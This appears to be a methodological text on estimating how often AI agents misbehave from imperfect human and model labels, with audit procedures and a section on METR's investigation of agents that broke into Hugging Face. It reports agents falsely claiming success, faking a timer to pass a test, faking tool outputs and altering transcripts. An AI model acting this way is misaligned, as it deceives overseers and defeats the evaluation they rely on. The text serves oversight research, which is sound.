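The strongest evidence against treating human labels as the truth comes from *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026). The study used 2,560 messages from an AI platform for schoolteachers, so its results may not carry over to long agent runs. Three trained coders and five language models labelled the messages with 72 possible codes, such as "grading" and "unit planning", and could give a message several codes. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on each message with the Jaccard index, which is 1 when two sets of codes match exactly and 0 when they share none. The average was 0.52 between two people, after three rounds of training, and 0.30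 between a person and a model. Judged by agreement with people, the usual standard, the models did clearly worse than the human coders.

An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced them. The researcher had a clear preference in 515 of the 555 pairs that compared a person's codes with a model's, choosing the person's in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%), a difference well within chance. But the models varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%.

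On some codes, the expert sided against an interpretation that the human coders shared. The human coders agreed fairly well on when to apply "ELA skills development", which concerns English language arts. But when one code set included it and the other didn't, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% if a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders had all applied the code too sparingly. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting work to pupils at different levels, the expert favoured the human coders, endorsing 86% of their disputed applications and 27% of the models'. The figures for single codes are rough because half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs.

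The expert's preference is also a human judgement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the coders. An expert who simply preferred more codes per message would also appear to find that people under-coded, since people gave 1.5 codes per message on average and the three highest-ranked models gave between 1.6 and 2.1. The study therefore doesn't establish that the models were right, but it does show that coders can agree well on an interpretation that an independent expert rejects. No agreement coefficient would have exposed this.

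The same thing could happen with A's transcripts. If both human readers overlook false claims that an agent only implies, they will count the machine's correct flags as false alarms. If 30 of the 147 apparent false alarms turned out to be real cases, precision would rise from 38% to 51%. The evaluator can have another expert read all 157 disagreements without being told which label came from the machine. The expert can also read a sample of the agreements to look for errors that the machine and the human readers share. A program can check whether the agent ran the tests, so nobody needs to judge that.

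### Can a model stand in for a human coder?

If people disagree with each other, a reading model can hardly agree with all of them. A fairer standard is whether it does as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test. At least three people label a sample, typically of 50 to 100 items. The test removes each person in turn and compares that person with the model:

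1. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the model and the share who agree with the removed person. The higher share wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
2. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items that the model wins, and ρ_h, the share that the removed person wins.
3. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model.
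4. Correct for having made several comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose two readers and the model label an agent's behaviour as cheating, and a third reader labels it as not cheating. When the test removes the third reader, the model wins because its label matches those of the two remaining readers, while the third reader's matches neither. When the test removes either of the other two, the model and the removed reader tie because they gave the same label.

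Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice can decide whether a model passes. In their experiments with ten datasets, nearly all models failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. A larger ε for experts makes economic sense because experts are expensive, but it allows a model to pass even if it is noticeably worse than the experts it replaces.

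In its basic form, the test is almost useless for rare behaviour. Suppose three readers correctly label 100 transcripts, two of which contain a false claim of success. A model that always answers "no" ties with every reader on 98 transcripts and loses on two. The difference of 0.02 is far below even the smallest recommended allowance, so the model passes. Something similar happened with a real set of news summary ratings, in which people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, the only model with similarly lopsided scores, passed the test on consistency, although its correlation with the human ratings on the whole dataset was just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives rare labels more weight. An evaluator can also use a sample in which about half of the transcripts show the behaviour.

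Omar and colleagues, who include all three developers of the original test, have since proposed a successor for projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than about 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a poor labeller is much less likely to pass this version. If the model that always says "no" replaced one of the three perfect readers, alpha would fall from 1 to 0.49.

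Omar and colleagues applied the new test to 18 models and 20 datasets. The datasets ranged from restaurant reviews to facial expressions but included no agent transcripts. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the dataset. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though the human labels there had an alpha of 0.90. A model that does well on one labelling task may fail on another, so an evaluator should run the test for each behaviour in the codebook.

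Both tests assume that the human labels, at least collectively, contain the right answer. A model that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score on the original test, so a model that is right where most people are wrong scores lower. Omar and colleagues state that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people. Unreliable human labels also make passing easier. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass the new test when human agreement fell below an alpha of 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

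A reading model can also pass the test and still produce labels that are unsuitable for some uses. The model in the invented corpus would pass the original test on A's transcripts, because it differs from perfect readers on only 3% of them, and it would pass on B's too. Its labels would still make A look worse than B, although both make false claims equally often.

### When experts disagree

Many qualitative researchers would reject the search for a correct label. In reflexive thematic analysis, a method developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the researcher's interpretation is part of the analysis. Two researchers can find different themes in the same interview without either being wrong, so agreement between them does not measure quality.

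Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) used Braun and Clarke's quality criteria in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*. Four experts compared human and machine codes for 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being, without knowing which were which. They preferred the machine's codes 61% of the time, but also found that the models split the material unnecessarily and missed latent meanings, which a speaker implies without stating. The 61% may overstate the models' performance, because the team had refined the prompt through eight versions, apparently on the same interviews.

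Whether a model's judgement of such material is good enough depends on the purpose. Han and colleagues found that an automatic judge of interview interpretations followed the broad pattern of human ratings when comparing models, but often differed from them on individual excerpts. They recommend using such judges to screen out weak models, but not to replace human judgement.

The objection from qualitative research is sound for a study that explores what agents do and why, but not for a claim such as "A falsely claimed success in 2% of its runs", because someone has to decide which transcripts count towards the percentage. Omar and colleagues similarly distinguish projects that need one label per item from projects that study the disagreement itself. A claim about frequency needs one label per item, but the evaluator can still admit that another way of deciding which transcripts count would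 have been reasonable.

Suppose an agent writes "this should work now" without having run the tests. One expert reads this as a claim of success and another as a guess. The evaluator can add a rule for hedged statements to the codebook, or publish one rate that includes them and one that doesn't. If one model does worse than another on both rates, the comparison doesn't depend on which expert is right.

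A majority vote is quicker but can discard the best-informed reading. Calderon and colleagues note that in hate speech research, often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises a text as offensive. Similarly, when Omar and colleagues compared models with human raters on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test against all the raters together, but three of those four failed against the Latinx raters alone. In a safety test, the lone dissenter may be the panel's only security engineer and the only reader to notice that an agent's edit switched off a check. The readers should therefore explain their disagreements before anyone counts votes.

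### Stated confidence

Because human reading time is scarce, evaluators can have the reading model give a confidence score with each label and then check the low-scoring labels themselves. A calibration curve shows how far these scores can be trusted. To draw it, the evaluator sorts the labels into bins by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, uses reference labels to calculate the share in each bin that are correct, and plots that share against confidence. The curve lies on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

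Liu and colleagues measured how often the models' codes matched those assigned by people at each level of stated confidence. Across the models, the codes matched 66% of the time when confidence was 0.9 or higher and 29% of the time when it was below 0.7. Agreement was therefore higher when the models were more confident, but if the human labels were right, the models were clearly overconfident. The human labels were probably not always right, since the blind expert preferred the models' codes about half the time, so the models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher than these figures.

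The models also used the confidence scale differently, so a cut-off that works for one may be useless for another. For Claude Opus 4.8, agreement with people rose steadily from 17% in its lowest confidence bin to 83% in its highest. GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a rule that sent everything below 0.9 to a person would have sent all of its labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave more than 91% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.7, and its agreement with people hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.9.

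Agreement among models also helped predict whether people had assigned the same code. When only one of the five models assigned a code, people had assigned it 12% of the time, compared with 63% when all five did. Even when the models were unanimous, then, people had not assigned the code 37% of the time.

A confidence score can be good enough for sorting labels without being a probability. Sorting requires only that labels with higher scores are correct more often, while a probability has to match the actual share of correct labels, which changes with the corpus. Suppose that half the transcripts in a validation set contain a false claim, and 90% of the flags with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. True cases are then nine times as likely as honest runs to receive such a flag. In a corpus where only 2% of runs contain a false claim, honest runs are 49 times as numerous as true cases, so only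 about 16% of the same flags would be correct. The order of the scores could stay the same, and reviewing the highest scores first would still find true cases fastest, but adding up the scores as if they were probabilities would greatly overstate the rate of false claims.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the model gave its confidence only for the codes it assigned, so those ratings couldn't help find codes it had missed. An evaluator who wants to find missed cases should have the model state its confidence for every transcript, including the unflagged ones, and have people read the "no" answers it is least sure of. People also need to read a random sample of the confident "no" answers. When METR's agent replaced the clock to fake a faster program, o4-mini gave it 0 out of 10 for cheating, so a search of only the doubtful cases would have missed it.

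## Estimating how common a behaviour is from imperfect labels

Human labels can correct a reading model's count as well as measure its errors. In the invented corpus, A and B each falsely claim success in 2% of their 5,000 runs, but the reading model flags 4.74% of A's runs and 2.78% of B's. The flagged share equals the true rate only if there are as many false alarms as missed cases. On A's transcripts, the reading model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 3%. With those error rates, false alarms and missed cases would be equal if A made false claims in 23% of its runs, and the flagged share is too high at any lower rate.

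### The misclassification correction

An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true rate, r, by rearranging the formula for the flag rate:

flagged share = Se × r + FPR × (1 − r) = FPR + r × (Se − FPR)

Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the bracket gives

r = (flagged share − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02 for A and (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.02 for B, so the gap between the models disappears. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers.

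The evaluator has to estimate the error rates, and when the behaviour is rare, a small mistake in the false-positive rate can change the corrected rate a great deal. Suppose people read 200 of A's honest runs and count how many the reading model flagged. The expected number is six, or 3%. If they count three, the corrected rate is 3.7%, and if they count nine, it is 0.3%. If they count ten or more, which happens about 8% of the time, the corrected rate is negative. The standard error of the false-positive rate is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or 1.2 points. The correction multiplies this by (1 − r) / (Se − FPR), which is 1.13, so the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points from this source alone. An estimate of 2% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 5%. Reducing this standard error to half a point would take about 1,500 honest runs.

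Errors in the sensitivity distort the corrected rate less. If the evaluator estimated sensitivity at 0.80 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate for A would be 2.3%. Lee and colleagues use this kind of asymmetry in a rule that divides the human labels between true cases and honest runs, based on a small pilot sample. For A, the rule allocates about 11 labels to honest runs for every label it allocates to true cases.

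The correction fails if the reading model flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects although human review had confirmed 23. The paper also warns that the sensitivity must refer to the same unit as the flagged share. For example, UK AISI's scans for giving up labelled single messages, so their sensitivity could not be used to correct a share of runs.

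### Sharing error rates between tested models

Measuring the error rates once and using them for every tested model can widen a false gap between models. In the invented corpus, using the average false-positive rate of 2% for both models would give corrected rates of 3.1% for A and 0.9% for B. The false gap would grow from 1.96 to 2.23 percentage points, because the correction divides it by 0.88 without removing its cause, the difference between the models' false-positive rates.

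*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased this false deficit to 33 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49).

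Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, which is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, for every tested model. In the biology test, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, which is a clear warning. When a behaviour is rare, J may be high even if the estimates are misleading. J is 0.87 for A and 0.89 for B, but using the same error rates for both makes the behaviour look more than three times as common in A as in B. Fiedler also recommends reporting the two components of J separately, which is more useful here because the false-positive rate causes most of the error.

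### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the count without estimating the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for many kinds of estimate. For a simple average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" of survey statistics. People label a random sample of the corpus, with 1 for a false claim and 0 for none, and the evaluator calculates

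estimate = machine's average on the unread transcripts + mean of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose people read a random sample of 400 of A's runs and find false claims in eight. The reading model flagged 19 of the same runs, seven of them correctly. The human rate minus the model's rate is (8 − 19) / 400, or −2.75 percentage points. The model flagged 4.74% of the other 4,600 runs, and adding the difference gives an estimate of 1.99%. This method is right on average however biased the reading model is, because the model's errors occur in a random sample in the same proportions as in the rest of the runs, apart from chance.

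The estimate is right on average, but it is less precise than one from the human labels alone. With only the 400 human labels, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400), or 0.70 percentage points. Adding the machine's labels in this way raises it to 0.93, as if people had read only about 230 transcripts. The standard error now depends mainly on how much the difference between human and machine labels varies. Human labels for a rare behaviour vary little because nearly all of them are 0. The differences vary more because the reading model mislabels 157 of A's runs, while only 100 contain a false claim.

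The plain estimator can overcorrect when the sample is unlucky. If the 400 human-labelled runs contain ten false claims and 25 flags, both somewhat more than expected, the human labels alone give an estimate of 2.5%. The reading model flagged 6.25% of the sample and 4.61% of the remaining runs, and the plain estimator subtracts the full difference of 1.64 percentage points, which gives 0.86%. This correction is far too large because most flags are false alarms, so a surplus of flags is only weak evidence of a surplus of false claims.

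The remedy is to subtract only part of the difference, using a weight w:

estimate = human average in the sample + w × (machine's average on the rest − machine's average in the sample)

With w = 1 this is the plain estimator, and with w = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best weight for A is about 0.35, which lowers the unlucky sample's estimate from 2.5% to 1.9%. This weight is close to the reading model's precision of 0.38, because an extra flag in the sample represents only about 0.38 of an extra true case. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. But an evaluator normally has to estimate the weight from the same labels, and eight true cases give little data for this.

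Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the standard errors of all these methods. Applied to the invented corpus, with 400 random human labels for each tested model, their formulas give these values in percentage points:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification correction | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 0.93 | 0.59 |
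| Human labels alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The plain version helps for B because the reading model makes only 59 errors on B's transcripts. The tuned version is best for both models, and for A it helps about as much as 170 extra human labels would. The estimated difference between A and B still has a standard error of about 0.75 points. An estimate of zero would show that the two-point gap in flags was misleading, but a real difference of up to 1.5 points would still be plausible.

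Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, the plain version is always at least as precise as the misclassification correction, and that no standard method using the same yes-or-no labels does better than the tuned version. They also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, using a tenth of the choices as human labels. The 90% confidence intervals for a chatbot's win rate were on average 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version and 76 to 96 points wide with the misclassification correction. The wider intervals are nearly useless, because a win rate can only lie between 0 and 100%. Lee and colleagues, who favour the correction, also found that on data of this kind none of their seven judges made it more precise than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on another benchmark.

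Lee and colleagues' main argument for the correction is that it remains valid when true cases are more or less common in the labelled set than in the corpus, provided the reading model's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore use a labelled set in which half the runs contain false claims. Prediction-powered inference would fail on such a set. If the set came from A's runs, the reading model would flag 46.5% of it, so the plain version would add the 3.5-point difference to A's flagged share and give an estimate of 8.2%. The correction's advantage helps an evaluator who wants to reuse old labels, but new tasks or a new tested model can change the error rates, as Fiedler's biology test shows.

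### Sampling rare behaviour with known probabilities

Oversampling flagged transcripts saves reading time when estimating a rate, just as it does when measuring sensitivity. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, offer a method for this, called design-based supervised learning. The evaluator must know the probability of selecting each transcript, and none of the probabilities may be zero. Every transcript that people read then receives a corrected value:

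corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / selection probability

For an unread transcript, the value is simply the prediction, and the average over all transcripts, read and unread, estimates the rate. The simplest prediction is the reading model's own label. Egami and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the human label from the machine's label and other known features, which for a transcript might include its length. They train it on one part of the human-labelled texts and apply it to another, so that it never predicts a label it was trained on.

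For A, the evaluator could split the runs into two strata, or sampling groups, and select 150 of the 237 flagged runs and 250 of the 4,763 unflagged ones for people to check. Each flagged run is selected with probability 0.63, so if people find it honest, its corrected value is 1 − 1/0.63, or −0.58. Each unflagged run is selected with probability 0.052, so if people find a false claim in it, its corrected value is about 19. If people find 57 false claims among the flagged runs and one among the unflagged, the values add up to about 109, or 2.2% of the corpus.

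The standard error of this design is about 0.35 points, half that of 400 randomly chosen human labels, so a random sample would need nearly 1,600 labels to match it. About 59% of the time, though, people find no missed cases among the 250 unflagged runs they label. The estimate is then about 1.8%, and the standard error calculated from the sample is much too small, because a stratum shows no variation when its sample contains no true cases. At 95% confidence, up to 57 of all the unflagged runs could contain false claims, which would put the rate at 2.9%. The evaluator should also report this upper limit.

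Dubois and colleagues recommend stratifying by the reading model's categories, its uncertainty and the test outcome when choosing transcripts for validation. The evaluator can also use this sample to estimate how common a behaviour is if they record each transcript's chance of being selected. For example, people could read half of the transcripts where the model gave an uncertain "no" and 5% of those where it gave a confident one.

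Egami and colleagues tested their method on short social-science texts, using 100 human labels per dataset and an older open model, flan-ul2. On a misinformation dataset, the model was right 78% of the time, but its raw count was off by 9 percentage points. The corrected estimate had practically no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points for the corrected estimate and 5.0 for human labels alone. The human labels therefore removed the bias, but the model added little precision. A more accurate model should add more, but Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections can also hide real differences.

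### Bad samples and wrong human labels

Each of these methods can fail if the evaluator chooses the labelled transcripts badly. If people read only flagged runs, the unflagged ones have a selection probability of zero, and no formula can recover the missed cases. The gap is less obvious when people skip the longest transcripts, or when the evaluator drops those the reading model refuses to label. The estimate then applies only to the remaining transcripts.

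Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method also assumes that the machine's predictions don't depend on the labelled data. If the evaluator used the same 400 transcripts to revise the prompt, the correction would probably be too small.

Errors in the human labels are at least as serious, because the methods assume those labels are correct. If people overlook 30 implied false claims by A, the true rate is 2.6%, but the estimates will centre on 2%. Having the same people label more transcripts would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

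### Discovering on one half and counting on the other

Even perfect labels can produce a misleading rate if the evaluator chose the category after looking at the transcripts being labelled. Suppose A and B behave identically and clustering sorts their 10,000 runs into 40 clusters of 250. Some clusters will contain more of A's runs than B's by chance. If the clusters varied independently, at least one would show a difference significant at the 5% level about 87% of the time, and at least one would be split 145 to 105 or more unevenly roughly 40% of the time. An evaluator looking for differences will pick that cluster and name it. Even if people then confirmed that all 250 runs fit the name, the difference between A and B would still be due to chance.

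Discovering categories and counting them on separate data solves this problem:

1. Split the tasks at random into two halves, keeping all runs of a task together.
2. Cluster only the first half, read the results and decide which behaviours to count.
3. Write a codebook entry for each of these behaviours, and fix the prompt and the method of estimation.
4. Label the second half with that codebook, have people label a sample of it, and estimate the rates from the second half alone.

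If the difference between A and B in the first half was due to chance, each is equally likely to show more of the behaviour in the second half. An evaluator who counts five behaviours in the second half still has to correct for five comparisons, but not for every cluster found in the first half. If the evaluator changes the codebook because of the second half, the final count requires new data.

Splitting the corpus in half makes the standard error of a rate about 40% larger and makes rare behaviour harder to discover. If agents tampered with the scoring program in ten runs, the first half will contain about five of them, which may be too few to form a cluster. If the budget allows, it is better to use the whole corpus for discovery and then run the agents on new tasks to count how often the behaviour occurs.

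### Repeated runs of the same task

The standard errors given so far treat every run as independent, but evaluators often run the same task many times. Dubois and colleagues describe a test with 40 security tasks and ten runs of each, 400 runs in all. If an agent cheated in 20 of them, or 5%, the usual formula would give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But all 20 cases might come from two tasks in which the agent cheated every time. The evaluator would then have seen cheating in two tasks out of 40, which is much weaker evidence about other tasks than 20 independent cases.

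When every task has the same number of runs, the evaluator can calculate the rate of cheating for each task and use the standard deviation of those rates, s:

standard error = s / √T

T is the number of tasks. Here s is 0.22, so the standard error is 3.5 points, more than three times the usual figure. In less extreme cases, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so 400 runs provide about as much information as 108 independent ones.

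The larger standard error applies to claims about how the agent behaves on tasks of this kind. If the claim concerns only these 40 tasks, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and ten runs of each may be enough to settle it. Published claims that a model "cheats in 5% of runs" are rarely worded as applying only to the tasks tested.

When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate the difference between them on each task and apply the formula to those differences. Corrected rates have no such simple formula, so Fiedler repeats the whole calculation on bootstrap samples, keeping the two models' results on each item together. Fiedler doesn't cover dependent test items, but an evaluator can adapt the method by resampling whole tasks with all their runs and human labels. Dubois and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which can separate variation between tasks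 from variation between runs. In the example with two affected tasks, the uncertainty comes from having only 40 tasks. Running each task 100 times would leave the standard error at 3.5 points, while using 160 tasks would roughly halve it.

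## Records, independent re-analysis and reporting

Readers can't tell from a published rate alone whether the evaluator sampled, labelled and corrected properly. To check, they need the records behind the rate, most of which are easy to keep if the evaluator saves them during the analysis.

| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Sampling rule, with any random seed | Whether the rule returns the same transcripts again |
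| List of excluded runs, with reasons | Whether leaving them out changed the result |
| Every version of the prompt and codebook, with dates | Whether the error rates belong to the version that produced the labels |
| Exact versions of the tested and reading models, with settings and dates | Whether a model changed partway through |
| Label for every transcript, flagged or not | Whether the counts add up, and where to look for missed cases |
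| Passage cited for each flag | Whether it is in the transcript and supports the label |
| Result of every configuration tried | Whether the evaluator picked a favourable one |
| Each person's labels, with every transcript's chance of selection | How often the reading model errs on each tested model |

For example, Dubois and colleagues published a revised refusal scanner but reported a score only for the previous version. Anyone with the human labels and the revised scanner's output could score it.

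The list of exclusions is easy to neglect, but exclusions can reverse a comparison. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) compares two OpenAI coding models on tasks in a computer terminal. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex in Transluce's runs, but it also timed out more often (49% against 29%). On the tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher. Both figures can be right, because the first includes failures caused by the time limit, while the second leaves out the tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex was too slow to finish, which may favor it. A reader who sees only one figure needs the exclusion rule to know what it measures.

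### Transluce's analysis plans

Evaluators can now have a coding agent write and run the whole analysis. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such agents may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples, and that the finished report doesn't reveal these mistakes. The agent's decisions are in its logs, but few people will search hundreds of lines for them. Transluce therefore added analysis plans to Docent in June 2026. A plan is a short Python script, usually written by a coding agent, that sets out the analysis in steps a person can inspect.

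A query step selects, groups or counts records with a database query. It uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time on the same data. A reading step sends each row of a query's result to a language model in a separate call, along with a prompt. 200 transcripts should therefore produce 200 answers, which makes a missing answer easy to notice. The model cites the items that support its claims.

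When the script runs, Docent first works out which steps depend on which and displays the plan, including the full prompt and the data the model will receive. It waits for a person to approve the reading steps, then runs everything in order and links each result to the computation that produced it.

Transluce demonstrates this on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that measures how many recent code changes from GitHub an agent can reproduce. It asked Claude Code to score the runs for possible cheating. The resulting plan had one query step, which selected 200 successful runs, and one reading step, in which GPT-5.5 judged each run against a definition of suspicious behaviour. Transluce reports that it found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes.

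Outsiders can also assess what a rate based on the plan would mean, but only because the query is visible. The rate would leave out failed attempts to cheat, because the query selects only successful runs. The query also sorts the runs by identification code and takes the first 200. This gives a random sample if the codes are random, but selects the oldest runs if the codes follow upload order.

Approval does not guarantee that a person has checked the plan. According to Transluce's documentation, a user can switch on automatic approval, and an instruction in the script overrides the user's setting. The coding agent that writes the plan can therefore also approve it, so a published plan should state whether a person gave the approval. Docent also stores the output of every step and reuses it if the step has not changed. This saves money, but rerunning a plan may return the old labels, so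 an auditor testing whether the labels are repeatable has to obtain new ones.

A complete trace shows how the evaluator reached a conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the labels are right. In the invented corpus, an auditor could follow all 237 flags for A and all 139 for B back to their transcripts, prompt and reading model without finding a discrepancy, and A would still look worse than B because of false alarms. A trace also covers only the plan that the evaluator shows, not any that the evaluator tried and discarded. Transluce lets users refine a reading model's instructions with human labels, and the record should identify those labels so that nobody counts them in the held-out set.

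### Checking an interpretation with Transect

Transluce's plans record the analysis of a whole collection. Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, helps a person check the interpretation of a single long run. AISI argued in its announcement that reviewers have to inspect both the supporting passages and how the automated analysis produced its judgement.

Transect produces an interactive report of a run, with a timeline of the agent's turns. The timeline shows recorded events, token use and the work of any sub-agents alongside the reading model's labels. Reviewers can check a label against the turns it refers to, and can export the underlying tables to compare runs. The evaluator writes the task's context and the permitted labels in a reusable file, and specifies the reading model and its settings separately, so another team can keep the same context and labels and change only the reading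 model.

*Transect* demonstrates the tool on a test of AI research that produced almost 13 million tokens. The combined view showed agents busy with operational work and writing the manuscript, with little evidence of a sustained stage of generating hypotheses. The apparent lack of such a stage is harder to check than a finding that something happened, because a reviewer can't trace a missing label to its source. The reviewer would have to read a random sample of the turns labelled as other work and look for hypotheses among them.

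### An audit in six steps

Suppose the evaluator of the invented corpus publishes the claim that A falsely claims success in 4.7% of its runs and B in 2.8%. An auditor can begin with the checks that take the least work and stop as soon as the claim fails one. The limits below are suggestions, but the auditor should choose the limits before starting.

1. Trace the headline number to its transcripts. The auditor recounts the flags, compares the 5,000 runs per model with the log of all runs started, and has a program search for every cited passage. Stop if the counts don't match exactly, if more than 1% of the passages are missing from the transcripts, or if about 100 or more of B's runs are unaccounted for, because false claims in those runs alone could close the gap.
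2. Redraw the sample. The auditor applies the recorded sampling rule to the full set of runs, and stops if it returns different transcripts. If the evaluator labelled only a sample, the same reading model should also label a fresh one. With 1,000 of A's runs in each sample, stop if the two flag rates differ by more than about 1.9 percentage points, which would rarely happen by chance.
3. Relabel blind. Two people who took no part in the original work read 50 flagged runs from each tested model, mixed with unflagged ones. Stop if correcting for the false alarms they find removes the gap.
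4. Rerun the labelling with a reading model from another developer, using the same codebook and a configuration that the evaluator hasn't already tried. Stop if the gap disappears or changes direction.
5. Plant known cases. The auditor adds 30 confirmed false claims by each tested model to the corpus. Stop if the original reading model misses seven or more from either, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its sensitivity were 90%.
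6. Recompute the claim. The auditor corrects both rates with the human labels and calculates the uncertainty by task. Stop if the interval for the difference includes zero, and report that the data don't establish a difference.

In the invented corpus, the audit would end at step 3. The readers would confirm about 19 of A's 50 flagged runs and 32 of B's. Applying those shares to all the flags gives about 90 true cases for A and 89 for B. The gap between the models shrinks from 98 flags to about one true case, with a standard error of about 16. The claim fails, but this doesn't show that the models are equally honest, because the audit would end before any search for missed cases.

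Steps 1 and 2 come first because they need almost no reading. If each transcript has 10,000 words and the auditor mixes in 100 unflagged runs, step 3 takes each reader more than 130 hours.

### What METR disclosed about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned during six days at OpenAI. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading.

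| Record | What METR discloses |
|---|---|
| Sampling rule | A text search that selected 1,196 of the transcripts; most of the search terms for an earlier, overlapping set of about 285 |
| Missing data | An estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Prompts and codebook | The subject of each of 12 scans, but not the prompts |
| Reading models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Terra for sorting messages by topic |
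| Labels | Totals and charts, not a label for every transcript |
| Cited passages | Up to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and paraphrases of others |
| Other configurations | Some results from earlier or looser scans |
| Human checks | Spot checks and examples of errors, but no error rate for the scans |

The most convincing part is the check for missing transcripts. The agents had exchanged messages on a shared board, so METR drew 100 random messages and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the writer of each one. In the early set of 285 transcripts, this search found the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. In a larger replication, OpenAI estimated that this set contained roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied the bigger set, in which the search traced 99 of 100 messages to a likely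 writer. Without the check, METR would have had to describe the incident from a minority of the activity, selected by keywords that pointed to an intrusion.

One of METR's two main numbers is better supported than the other. The count of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board closely matches the 1,196 transcripts returned by the text search, which anyone with the files could repeat. The count of roughly 700 agents that joined the attack comes from Sol's labels, for which METR gives no error rate. METR tested its reconstructed timestamps far more thoroughly than those labels. It hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours, with a median error of 12 seconds.

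Estimates of tampering depended heavily on the codebook. Sol found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The scan for successful tampering found 96 transcripts but missed some cases that METR already knew about, so METR expects the true number to be higher. Quoting an output from a transcript also does not prove that a tool call really returned it, because agents had faked the output of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, but a program that checks whether a quoted passage appears in the transcript would accept them all.

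METR discloses several problems with its reading model, Sol. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled the investigators. Having another developer's model read a few hundred of the transcripts would have tested this directly, though OpenAI's confidentiality rules may have made that difficult.

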